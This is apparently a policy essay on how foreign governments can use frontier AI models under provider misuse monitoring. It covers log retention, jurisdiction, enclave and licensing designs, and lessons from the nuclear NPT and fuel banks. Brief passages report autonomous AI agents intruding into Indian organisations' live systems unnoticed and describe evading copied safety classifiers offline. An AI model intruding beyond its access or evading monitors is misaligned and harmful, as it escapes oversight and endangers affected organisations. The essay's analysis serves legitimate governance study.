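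*GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?* (Bordoloi, 2025) gives the example of a senior official in India's Defence Ministry who repeatedly asks a chatbot about the range and capabilities of hypersonic missiles. A few weeks of such questions would show what the ministry is interested in and what it doesn't know, even if the official never pasted in a secret document.

A provider's records can also protect a country. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a critical alert because AI agents acting on their own had got into live systems at Indian organisations. None of the organisations noticed, and according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), every case came to light only when the provider disclosed it after an internal review. Without records, the provider would have had little to review. But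 India also had to rely on a foreign company to find the intrusions and decide when to disclose them. Indian rules give organisations six hours to report an incident once they notice it, so the deadline doesn't cover incidents they never notice. A government could make prompt disclosure to its own agency a condition of using the service.

### Thirty days of records

Before Fable 5, many businesses had negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic did not keep their requests and answers after processing them. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept both for 30 days when customers use Fable 5 or similarly capable models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that at launch the rule overrode existing agreements and customers could not opt out.

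Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company can't just check each request and delete it. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and spying and extortion campaigns tend to show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a simpler example from an OpenAI executive. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Either question alone might come from a network administrator doing routine work.

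By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each viewing goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. These rules seriously limit snooping by employees, but they don't protect a ministry's data from a court order.

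The retention period also matters, because keeping records longer makes slow misuse easier to detect but exposes more data to theft. If a hospital sends 2,000 requests a day, a thief who broke into the store under the 30-day rule would find about 60,000 of its exchanges. If an attacker asks one of those forty questions every two days, any 30-day window contains only 15 of them. Keeping records for 90 days would capture all forty, but would leave 180,000 of the hospital's exchanges in storage.

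Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular with business customers, and in September it announced a redesign called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the records in their cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of misuse, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. The system is free apart from the cloud company's storage charges. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped with the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* calls these customers "a self-selected group of large buyers". Anthropic lists the public sector among the industries it consulted but names no government.

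Sending alerts to the customer works well for a bank, which wants to know if an employee is misusing the model. It works badly if the customer is a government agency using the model to break into a neighbouring country's power grid, because the agency would receive the alert about itself. Anthropic still has other controls, though. Until the redesign is ready, some customers can use Fable models with zero retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers. Anthropic can also withdraw this arrangement.

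OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a slightly different system, Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can then act against the account without its staff having read anything. However, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it is legally required to report. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Staff could then read that customer's flagged requests.

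A provider can learn something from alerts alone. If a foreign ministry usually triggers two cyber alerts a week and suddenly triggers sixty, the provider can guess that something has happened, though it would learn far more from the requests themselves.

Neither company designed its system for individual accounts. When a doctor in a public hospital pastes patient notes into a personal chatbot account, the ordinary consumer terms apply to the notes, whatever the health ministry has negotiated. In countries where few institutions can afford business contracts, most official information may reach providers through personal accounts.

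### Whose law applies to the records

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over whether American investigators could use a warrant to get emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires communications and remote computing companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A company that processes customers' requests over the internet probably qualifies. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to get the content. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives intelligence agencies separate powers, including seeking court orders to monitor foreign governments.

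Moving the records to a customer's own cloud account offers limited protection, because the storage providers Anthropic gives as examples, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American companies covered by the CLOUD Act. Encryption protects the records better. If only the customer can use the keys, the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over, and the Act doesn't create a duty to decrypt. But Anthropic's detection software has to read the records to find misuse, so the customer must give it some way to do so.

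The recipient country's law also applies. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to the destination country. Some industries face stricter rules. As Lakshmi T notes, the Reserve Bank of India requires companies to store payment data only in India. Its 2019 guidance lets them process the data abroad if they delete the foreign copy within about a day. A bank would break this rule if it sent payment data to a model whose provider kept requests in the United States for 30 days.

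Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires a company to show that it has proper safeguards before it sends personal data abroad. To process sensitive data such as health records outside Kenya, the company also needs the person's consent. The government can order companies to process some kinds of data on servers in Kenya. Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Brazil. It allows transfers on several grounds, including standard contract clauses set by the national data protection authority, so a provider can meet much of the law by signing a contract with those clauses.

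A provider may be unable to obey both its home country's laws and those of the country it serves. Suppose an American court orders it to hand over a Nairobi hospital's records and Kenyan law forbids this. Kenya's data commissioner can fine a company at most 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Brazil's maximum is higher, at 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. An American company that defied its own courts could face much worse, so it would probably hand over the records and pay the Kenyan fine. The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. India, Kenya and Brazil have not announced any.

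These data protection laws also cover only part of what a government wants to protect. They give rights to people whose personal data a company holds, but a finance ministry's draft plan to devalue the currency may contain no personal data. In that case, the ministry has to protect the plan through its contract with the provider or by not sending it.

Storing records at home gives the state more control over them, but it doesn't necessarily give citizens more privacy. A journalist investigating the police may prefer to have her questions stored in Oregon, where the police would need foreign help to get them. India's data protection Act lets the government exempt its own agencies from many of its duties, and Brazil's doesn't cover data processed solely for national defence or public security.

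### Who decides what counts as misuse

The provider is the first to decide which uses to allow, because it writes the usage policy and trains the classifiers. Few people would object to a ban on making nerve agents. The harder cases are requests that the law of the customer's country permits and the provider forbids, or the reverse.

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after disagreements with Anthropic over whether they could use it for surveillance or weapons systems. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The US government could turn to other American companies and punish Anthropic for refusing, but a smaller government in the same dispute would have little to threaten the company with. That may be good for its citizens if the government wants help tracking protesters, but bad for them if it wants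 help investigating a kidnapping and a classifier blocks the request because it mistakes it for the same kind of surveillance.

The opposite conflict arises when a government forbids what the provider allows. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes the "promotion of homosexuality" a crime. A health worker in Kampala might ask a model to draft an HIV-prevention leaflet for gay men, which most American companies would consider an ordinary request. If the records of the request are abroad, the Ugandan government has to ask the company for them, and the company can refuse. If a Ugandan operator runs the service, it may have to hand them over.

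One reasonable division would be for providers to block a short list of severe misuses everywhere, such as work on biological weapons and attacks on other people's systems, and for each country's law to govern the rest. Providers would still have to refuse some government demands for records, or monitored access would become a means of persecution. They would also have to keep the list short. Governments would soon stop trusting a provider that stored every ministry's requests in order to catch bioterrorists and then used the records to enforce its own views on election advertising.

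Someone also has to settle disputes over particular cases. Under OpenAI's system, a suspended customer can share its records with the company and appeal, and the company then reviews its own decision. This is quick, but not very reassuring to a ministry that thinks the company has misread the country's laws.

### Five designs compared

Companies and researchers have developed or proposed several ways to monitor misuse without giving a foreign provider so much information or power.

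| Design | Status | Who holds the weights | Who sees requests | Who can suspend users | New theft risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference in the customer's country | In use in some countries | The provider, on a cloud company's local machines | The provider's or cloud company's systems | The provider, the cloud company or their government | Weights sit in more places |
| Licensed national operator | Proposal | The operator | The operator, and perhaps inspectors | The operator | Outsiders could steal the weights, or the operator could copy them |
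| Local classifiers with only alerts sent abroad | Partial versions in early rollout | The provider | Automated systems, then the customer's staff | The provider | Attackers could copy a local classifier and practise against it |
| Hardware that keeps data encrypted in use | Hardware on sale; use for monitoring frontier models still exploratory | The provider, or a local host with an encrypted copy | Software inside the protected area | Whoever controls the keys | Someone with physical access could break the protection |
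| International body for appeals and audits | Proposal | The provider | The provider, and the body in disputed cases | The provider, subject to appeal | Spies could target the body's case files |

Indian customers can use Claude on Amazon's machines in India, so their requests need not leave the country. Local storage alone is a weaker guarantee. OpenAI lets eligible business customers choose among ten regions for storage, including India, but it can process requests within the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. An Indian company's records could therefore be stored in India even though its requests were processed elsewhere. None of the ten regions is in Africa or Latin America, so a hospital in Nairobi or São Paulo can't buy even local storage. For newer models, OpenAI charges customers who choose a region 10% more.

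Under licensed transfer, an approved company or agency in each country would run its own copy of the model. The operator's staff would know local languages and law, but the provider would depend on the operator to report misuse by the government that owns or licenses it. The holders of frontier models would probably find this the hardest design to accept.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems keep the stored records with the customer, but requests still have to reach the model. The Stack points out that Anthropic's customers must store their data where the company's systems can monitor it. A stricter version would run the classifier entirely on the customer's machine and send out only alerts. The ministry would reveal less, but it could switch the classifier off or feed it false records, so the provider would need a way to check that the classifier was still running. Someone who copied the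 classifier could also try thousands of disguised requests against it offline, without the provider seeing the failed attempts.

Computers normally decrypt data before working on it, so whoever runs the machine could read it. Some newer chips can create an isolated area, called an enclave, that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. The chip first produces a signed description of the software running inside. The customer's computer sends its request only if this description matches the version the customer agreed to. The enclave then decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer. A safety classifier inside the same enclave could raise an alert without exposing the text.

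An enclave can protect the model's owner too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes providers' fear that an administrator or cloud employee could copy a model running on a remote server. With an enclave, a provider could send encrypted weights to a data centre in Nairobi and release the key only to software it had approved. This could let a country host a frontier model without being able to copy it.

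The protection isn't perfect. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from up-to-date enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a government hosting it would have. Updates are another problem, since a provider might change its classifier every week to block new jailbreaks, and the customer would have to inspect each version or take it on trust. Alerts are also hard to contest when nobody can inspect the system that produced them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

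**A shared international body.** Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would promote access while checking that countries follow safety rules. Its auditors would mostly inspect data centres, and one method he cites shows whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. An appeals body would need to see much more. If a provider suspended a Congolese hospital, the hospital could give the body the flagged exchanges, and a panel with a doctor and a security specialist could rule within, say, three days. The body could also send test questions in Swahili or Lingala to measure how often the classifiers wrongly block them. The body would add no copies of the weights, so it would carry less risk for providers than a national operator. Its rulings would bind a provider only if the provider, and probably its government, had agreed to obey them.

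These designs can be combined. A country could host inference on its own soil, with classifiers in an enclave and an outside body for appeals. Each part solves a different problem but adds cost, so poorer countries would probably have to share data centres and reviewers.

### Local computers and foreign control

Running inference in India changes where the data goes but not who controls the model. Anthropic rents the machines from Amazon, and both companies have to obey American orders about who may use the model. Another order like the one in June could cut off access in India even if the records stayed where they were.

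The Indian government treats local hosting and reliable access as separate problems. A data centre in Mumbai would not have protected the country against abrupt cut-offs. According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), the government wanted that protection before building models such as Claude into the country's digital infrastructure.

Only the licensed operator in the table could keep serving people after the provider wanted to stop, because it would have a usable copy of the model. Encrypted hardware can remove this advantage. If the weights run only in an enclave whose key expires every seven days, and the provider stops renewing the key, the model stops working within a week, even though the file is still on a disk in Nairobi. A 180-day key would give the country six months to find a replacement, but it would also leave the provider unable to stop misuse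 by the operator for up to six months. The two sides could negotiate how long the key lasts, and might accept a long key for a model that translates school textbooks and a short one for a model that can write exploits.

### What CERT-In sends to Mythos

Free Press Journal reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, is already using Anthropic's Mythos on limited datasets in an isolated environment, which reduces how much sensitive information it exposes. But the officials quoted in the article say only that they will "slowly route" what they want to test, and Anthropic has not published details of the arrangement.

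The easiest way for any country to limit what monitoring exposes is to send the model less information. An agency can give a model one part of a tax system's code to examine and leave out passwords, network addresses and taxpayers' records. But some of the worst flaws come from the way several parts work together, and a model given only one part will miss them.

The results are also exposed, even if CERT-In limits the input. If Mythos finds a way into a government payment system, its answer describes an unrepaired flaw, which is probably more sensitive than anything CERT-In sent. If Anthropic's usual 30-day rule applies, that description could be stored under American jurisdiction for a month. CERT-In can reduce the danger by testing only as much software as its engineers can repair quickly. If they fix a flaw within ten days, the record is of little use to a spy for the remaining twenty.

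## What the nuclear record shows about trading access for restraint

Governments have already tried sharing the benefits of a dangerous technology in return for restraint. Since 1970, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has promised countries help with civil nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. An even closer parallel to using an AI model through an API is an arrangement known as assured fuel, in which a country runs its reactors on uranium that someone else has enriched and does without its own enrichment plant.

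### What the treaty trades

The treaty counts the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded nuclear devices before 1967. Any other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Most of the bargain is in four articles.

| Article | Who it binds | What they promise | Nearest equivalent in the AI trade |
|---|---|---|---|
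| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Not building or spreading frontier models (in the stronger version) |
| III | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept inspections covering all their civil nuclear material | Monitoring for misuse |
| IV | All members | To respect each other's right to peaceful nuclear energy and share equipment and knowledge | Broad, dependable use of frontier models |
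| VI | All members, but mainly the five | To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | None |

Nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board includes developing countries, whereas under monitored access the AI supplier's own staff would look for misuse.

The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes a two-tier system of nuclear haves and have-nots, which many of the have-nots openly criticised as unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The non-nuclear states' promises take effect immediately and inspectors can check them, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, yet all five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons and China is building more.

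Proposals to trade AI access for restraint lack even a weak counterpart to Article VI of the NPT, which commits parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Usually, recipients would accept limits while the holders of frontier models go on building stronger ones. A government that considers the NPT unfair would have more reason to object to this arrangement.

Even so, nearly every country joined the NPT. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea came close. It joined in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992, and by then it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

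### Whether civil help spreads the bomb

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) argues that sharing civil nuclear technology helps countries build weapons, which would mean that Article IV undermines Article II. Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists, and he concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

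Other researchers found similar links for narrower kinds of help. Brown and Kaplow reported in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Matthew Kroenig found the same for "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He was one of four researchers who replied to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*. If only sensitive assistance is dangerous, suppliers can share reactors and withhold enrichment plants, much as an AI company can sell a model's answers and withhold its weights. If Fuhrmann is right, withholding only the sensitive technology gives much less protection.

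Hymans (2011) doubts that civil nuclear help even increases a country's technical capacity to build weapons. He argues that it may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to do so. For example, a physicist trained at a foreign university may take a job there instead of going home to work on a bomb.

The most detailed challenge comes from Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also draws the attention of foreign intelligence services and gives a country more to lose if suppliers impose sanctions. His data show, for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, whether it had a power reactor operating or under construction and whether it started a weapons programme the following year.

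| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, before adjustments | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years under US sanctions, as a share of years spent pursuing a bomb | 29% | 8.9% |

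Countries that can afford reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build anyway, so the first row is weaker support for Fuhrmann than it seems. When Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with energy programmes, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. For a country with a 0.2% chance each year, that increase would raise the chance over thirty years from about 6% to 8%. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. When he counted only operating reactors, countries that had them were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme, without adjusting for other factors.

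The results depend on very few cases. Miller's percentages correspond to about four weapons programmes started in countries with energy programmes and eleven in countries without them. Iran counts as one of the four, although work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the unadjusted difference is far from statistically significant. The data therefore can't rule out a moderate effect, though they make a very large one unlikely.

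Another difference is that Miller studied nuclear energy programmes, while Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Cooperation in general may help a country towards a bomb while a full energy programme restrains it, because an energy programme creates a large industry that depends on foreign suppliers.

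Closer scrutiny did not clearly make American assessments more accurate. Among countries pursuing a bomb, intelligence agencies were less likely to miss progress in those with reactors, but about three times as likely to exaggerate it. These figures leave out countries that weren't seeking weapons, so they don't measure how often the agencies wrongly suspected such countries. That rate would be the closer parallel to false alarms in AI monitoring.

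### How dependence restrained Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes in the 1970s, and energy programmes soon afterwards. In 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear activities. Miller cites an account of a meeting where most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept the American demands. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada also warned that it would not supply reactors unless South Korea dropped a plant for separating plutonium. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

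Sweden came to depend on American nuclear technology more gradually. In the late 1940s it designed its energy programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its officials had decided that American-style reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States had kept the price of that uranium low to encourage this choice, which came with American inspections. Sweden had other reasons for giving up the bomb, but this dependence made a bomb harder to build.

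These countries were all friendly with the United States, and Miller calls them easy cases. Washington had also threatened to withdraw military protection or aid from Taiwan and South Korea, and those threats may have mattered more than the fuel. Dependence did little to restrain countries when the United States had other priorities. Washington waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan, and both built nuclear weapons.

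The cases still show why an access bargain is hard to design. Access helped restrain Taiwan because the United States could take it away, and developing countries fear that same power in monitored access. An unconditional guarantee of fuel would have protected Taiwan's electricity supply but removed some of the pressure on Taiwan to stop its weapons programme. An agreement could reconcile these aims by guaranteeing supply unless the recipient breaks specific rules, and letting someone other than the supplier judge whether it has.

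A supplier also loses this kind of leverage when its customers have alternatives. Miller (2024) argues that assistance has become less useful as leverage because the American position in the civil nuclear market has declined, and that other countries now trust the United States less to keep nonproliferation bargains. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a joint report with CSIS, predicts that sanctions will become less effective too, as countries find ways to limit the damage. American AI companies are in a stronger position for now, but their customers can already switch to Chinese models that are a few months behind.

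### Why the treaty's effect is hard to measure

Very few of the countries that joined the NPT have built a bomb, but many of them never wanted one. Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty that has no effect, and ten of them want a bomb. If two of those ten join, along with 88 of the other 90, about 2% of members will pursue a bomb, compared with 80% of the countries that stayed out, and the treaty will look extremely effective.

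Countries choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which creates a selection problem for researchers trying to measure its effect. Researchers can't assign membership at random, and they can't rely on asking governments about their intentions, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

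CSIS considers a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt so far. They used observable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with very similar non-members. In the matched group, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If the comparison is fair, membership reduced the chance by more than four-fifths.

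Two countries that look alike in the data can still have different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. This is stronger evidence of a real effect than the simple membership figures, but the true effect could still be much smaller than the estimate.

Selection also complicates the research on civil nuclear help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore receive civil help and want a bomb, even if neither causes the other. A government that has already decided to build a bomb may also ask for civil help as cover.

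Miller tried to address this by measuring energy programmes a year before weapons programmes and adjusting for rivalries, military disputes and nuclear-armed allies. He did not adjust for NPT membership or the amount of nuclear assistance. An energy programme might lead to weapons through the assistance that comes with it, and adjusting for that assistance would hide the effect. The results hardly changed when he added some of these factors as a check.

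An AI bargain could look successful for the same reason. Malawi could promise not to train a frontier model and keep the promise for decades because it can't afford to train one. To find out whether the bargain had changed anything, researchers would have to look at the few members that could realistically build or buy a frontier model.

### Reactor fuel without the enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A country with a large enrichment plant for reactor fuel is therefore fairly close to having bomb material, while a country that buys its fuel gets the electricity without the means to make that material.

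Suppliers have repeatedly asked other countries to accept this division. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes a new wave of such proposals, including American cooperation agreements that set a "Gold Standard". The United Arab Emirates accepted that standard in 2009, giving up enrichment and plutonium separation in return for American cooperation. The agreement also let it ask for new terms if the United States later gave a neighbour a better deal. Few other countries have made the same promise, and two early disputes help explain why.

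In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India accepted inspections there. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied. Four years later, Congress made nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the recipient's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. India refused, arguing that the new law could not change the 1963 agreement.

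President Carter approved further fuel in 1980 despite strong opposition in Congress. In 1982 India, France and the United States agreed that France would supply the fuel instead and that inspections at Tarapur would continue. China and Russia later supplied fuel too. India never accepted the inspections that Congress had demanded, and it tested more weapons in 1998. The cut-off therefore made India distrust American supply without securing the restraint that the United States wanted.

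India asked for better protection the next time. In the civil nuclear agreement the two countries signed in 2008, the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve. If supplies still failed, the United States would convene other friendly suppliers, including France, Russia and Britain, to restore them. These promises are much more specific than the assurance about AI access that Krishnan described in June 2026. American negotiators could use the 2008 clauses as a starting point for AI, though the reserve would be hard to copy.

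**Eurodif.** In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent about $1 billion towards Eurodif, a European company building an enrichment plant in France, and took an indirect stake that entitled Iran to 10% of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for the loan back. They later revived the programme and asked for enriched uranium, but France refused to deliver it. A settlement in 1991 returned the money and left Iran with its shares, but Iran never received any enriched uranium.

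Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that their country needs its own enrichment plants. But Iran broke off the arrangement first and had no working power reactor to fuel in the 1980s, which weakens their case. Miller notes that enrichment is hard to justify economically for a small energy programme. Still, Iran's stake gave it no practical way to get uranium out of a plant in France. African governments that bought a share in an AI data centre abroad would likewise have no practical way to get their computing time if the host country withheld it, whatever the contract said.

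### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA tried to remove the supplier's politics from the decision by creating its own uranium bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, pledged $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway provided nearly all of it. The bank opened in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan and received its uranium in 2019. The IAEA owns the 90 tonnes stored there, about enough to fill one large reactor and run it for three years.

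A country can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it can't get fuel on the commercial market or from another government.
2. It has an agreement with the IAEA that puts all its nuclear material under inspection.
3. The IAEA has concluded that it has not diverted declared material, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with its compliance.

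The IAEA's director general decides whether a country qualifies to buy from the agency's uranium bank. The country pays the market price in advance so that the agency can replace what it sells. The buyer must use the uranium to generate electricity and can't enrich it further. A country cut off by an American president over a trade dispute could still qualify, but one whose inspection record was under investigation could not. The bank thus distinguishes countries that lose their supply because of politics from those that lose it because of a breach, which the Tarapur agreement failed to do.

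The IAEA's 35-member board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar reserve in Russia. Many developing countries feared that once a guaranteed supply existed, the nuclear powers would ask why anyone else needed an enrichment plant. President George W. Bush had given them some reason to worry in 2004, when he proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment equipment to countries without a working plant. Article IV mentions a right to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't name enrichment, so countries disagree about whether the right includes it.

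The bank won approval partly because customers do not have to renounce enrichment or give up any existing rights. Its supporters hope that countries will choose not to build enrichment plants once they feel secure about their fuel supply, so the bank is closer to insurance than to a trade of access for restraint.

No state is known to have drawn on the bank. That may mean the bank discourages political cut-offs, since a supplier gains little by stopping fuel that the customer can replace. It may also mean that the commercial market has worked well enough without the bank, as it mostly had before the bank opened, and there is no good way to tell which. The bank also has practical limits. It holds uranium as a compound that a factory must still turn into fuel rods for a particular reactor, and Miller counted only twelve countries that make rods for the most common type of reactor. The bank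 is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA had to arrange shipping routes through Russia and China.

### A reserve for model answers

A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so a cut-off leaves its owner time to find another supplier. Access to an API can end within hours, as happened in June 2026. While access lasts, a country can prepare for some needs by having a frontier model translate textbooks, draft treatment guidelines or find flaws in government software, but it can't store answers to questions that its doctors haven't asked yet. To keep the general ability to answer new questions, it would have to train its own model on the frontier model's answers, a practice called distillation that providers are trying to prevent.

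The nearest AI equivalent of the fuel bank would be a copy of a frontier model, and the computers to run it, controlled by a neutral body. If the body ran the model only for countries that had lost access without breaking the rules, it would need enough computing power for a whole country's hospitals and ministries, all of which might need the model on the same day. Maintaining that capacity would cost far more than storing 90 tonnes of uranium in a warehouse.

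The reserve would also lose its value quickly. Uranium stored in 2019 still works in a reactor, but open-weight models, now roughly two to seven months behind the frontier, would soon match a stored AI model. If the reserve's model were more than seven months old, a government could probably download one as good for free. The provider would therefore have to hand over each new model soon after release, when theft would worry it most. For ordinary work such as answering patients' questions, a good open-weight model on local servers is already a better reserve than the one the fuel bank offers reactor owners.

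Uranium and model weights differ even more when it comes to theft. If a kilogram of enriched uranium is stolen, the owner can detect the loss by weighing what remains, and the thief has only that kilogram. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original on the provider's disk and can make a million more copies at almost no cost. A neutral reserve would create another place to steal the weights from. Encrypted hardware could reduce that risk, but countries relying on the reserve would then also depend on whoever controlled the keys.

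Buying the product instead of the plant also leaves some danger in both fields. A reactor makes plutonium as it burns fuel. Suppliers can reduce this risk by taking back the spent fuel, as Russia agreed to do for Iran's reactor at Bushehr. An AI company can't take back answers that a customer has saved to train another model.

### Whether nuclear nonproliferation is the right model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) bases its argument on three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses, it needs no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, and it becomes strategically valuable by degrees, while even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. The paper describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that others can't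 get without them.

Belfield disagrees about the ingredient. He points out that each specialised good subject to the nuclear suppliers' export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes an NPT for advanced chips, under which only countries that regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard could import them. Horowitz and Kahn respond to this kind of proposal by arguing that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, that the supply chain won't stay this concentrated, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his scheme.

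Chips may be scarce enough to limit how many organisations can train a new frontier model, but once a developer publishes the weights, running the model takes far fewer chips. The lag of a few months suggests that scarcity has so far delayed the spread of capable models more than it has limited it. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls mainly gain time, which governments then have to decide how to use. That fits withholding a hacking tool until defenders have repaired their software, but it does not support asking countries for a permanent promise.

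The argument about degrees is right for AI as a whole but less so for particular abilities. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own about a month after Kimi K3 had built none in a browser test. A defender may care more about that step than about years of gradual improvement in general ability. Even so, an Article II for AI would be hard to write. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, but a treaty that banned models more capable than today's best would within a year ban models that anyone could download. Members would have to keep moving the limit, and every change would reopen the argument about who sets it.

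A country gives up more when the technology it renounces has many uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country that renounces the bomb can still have as many reactors as it wants. A country that promised not to build frontier models would give up part of an industry that it hopes will improve its schools, farms and factories. That promise would be closer to a ban on uranium enrichment, which Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never required and which developing countries have resisted even when the IAEA offered to guarantee the fuel.

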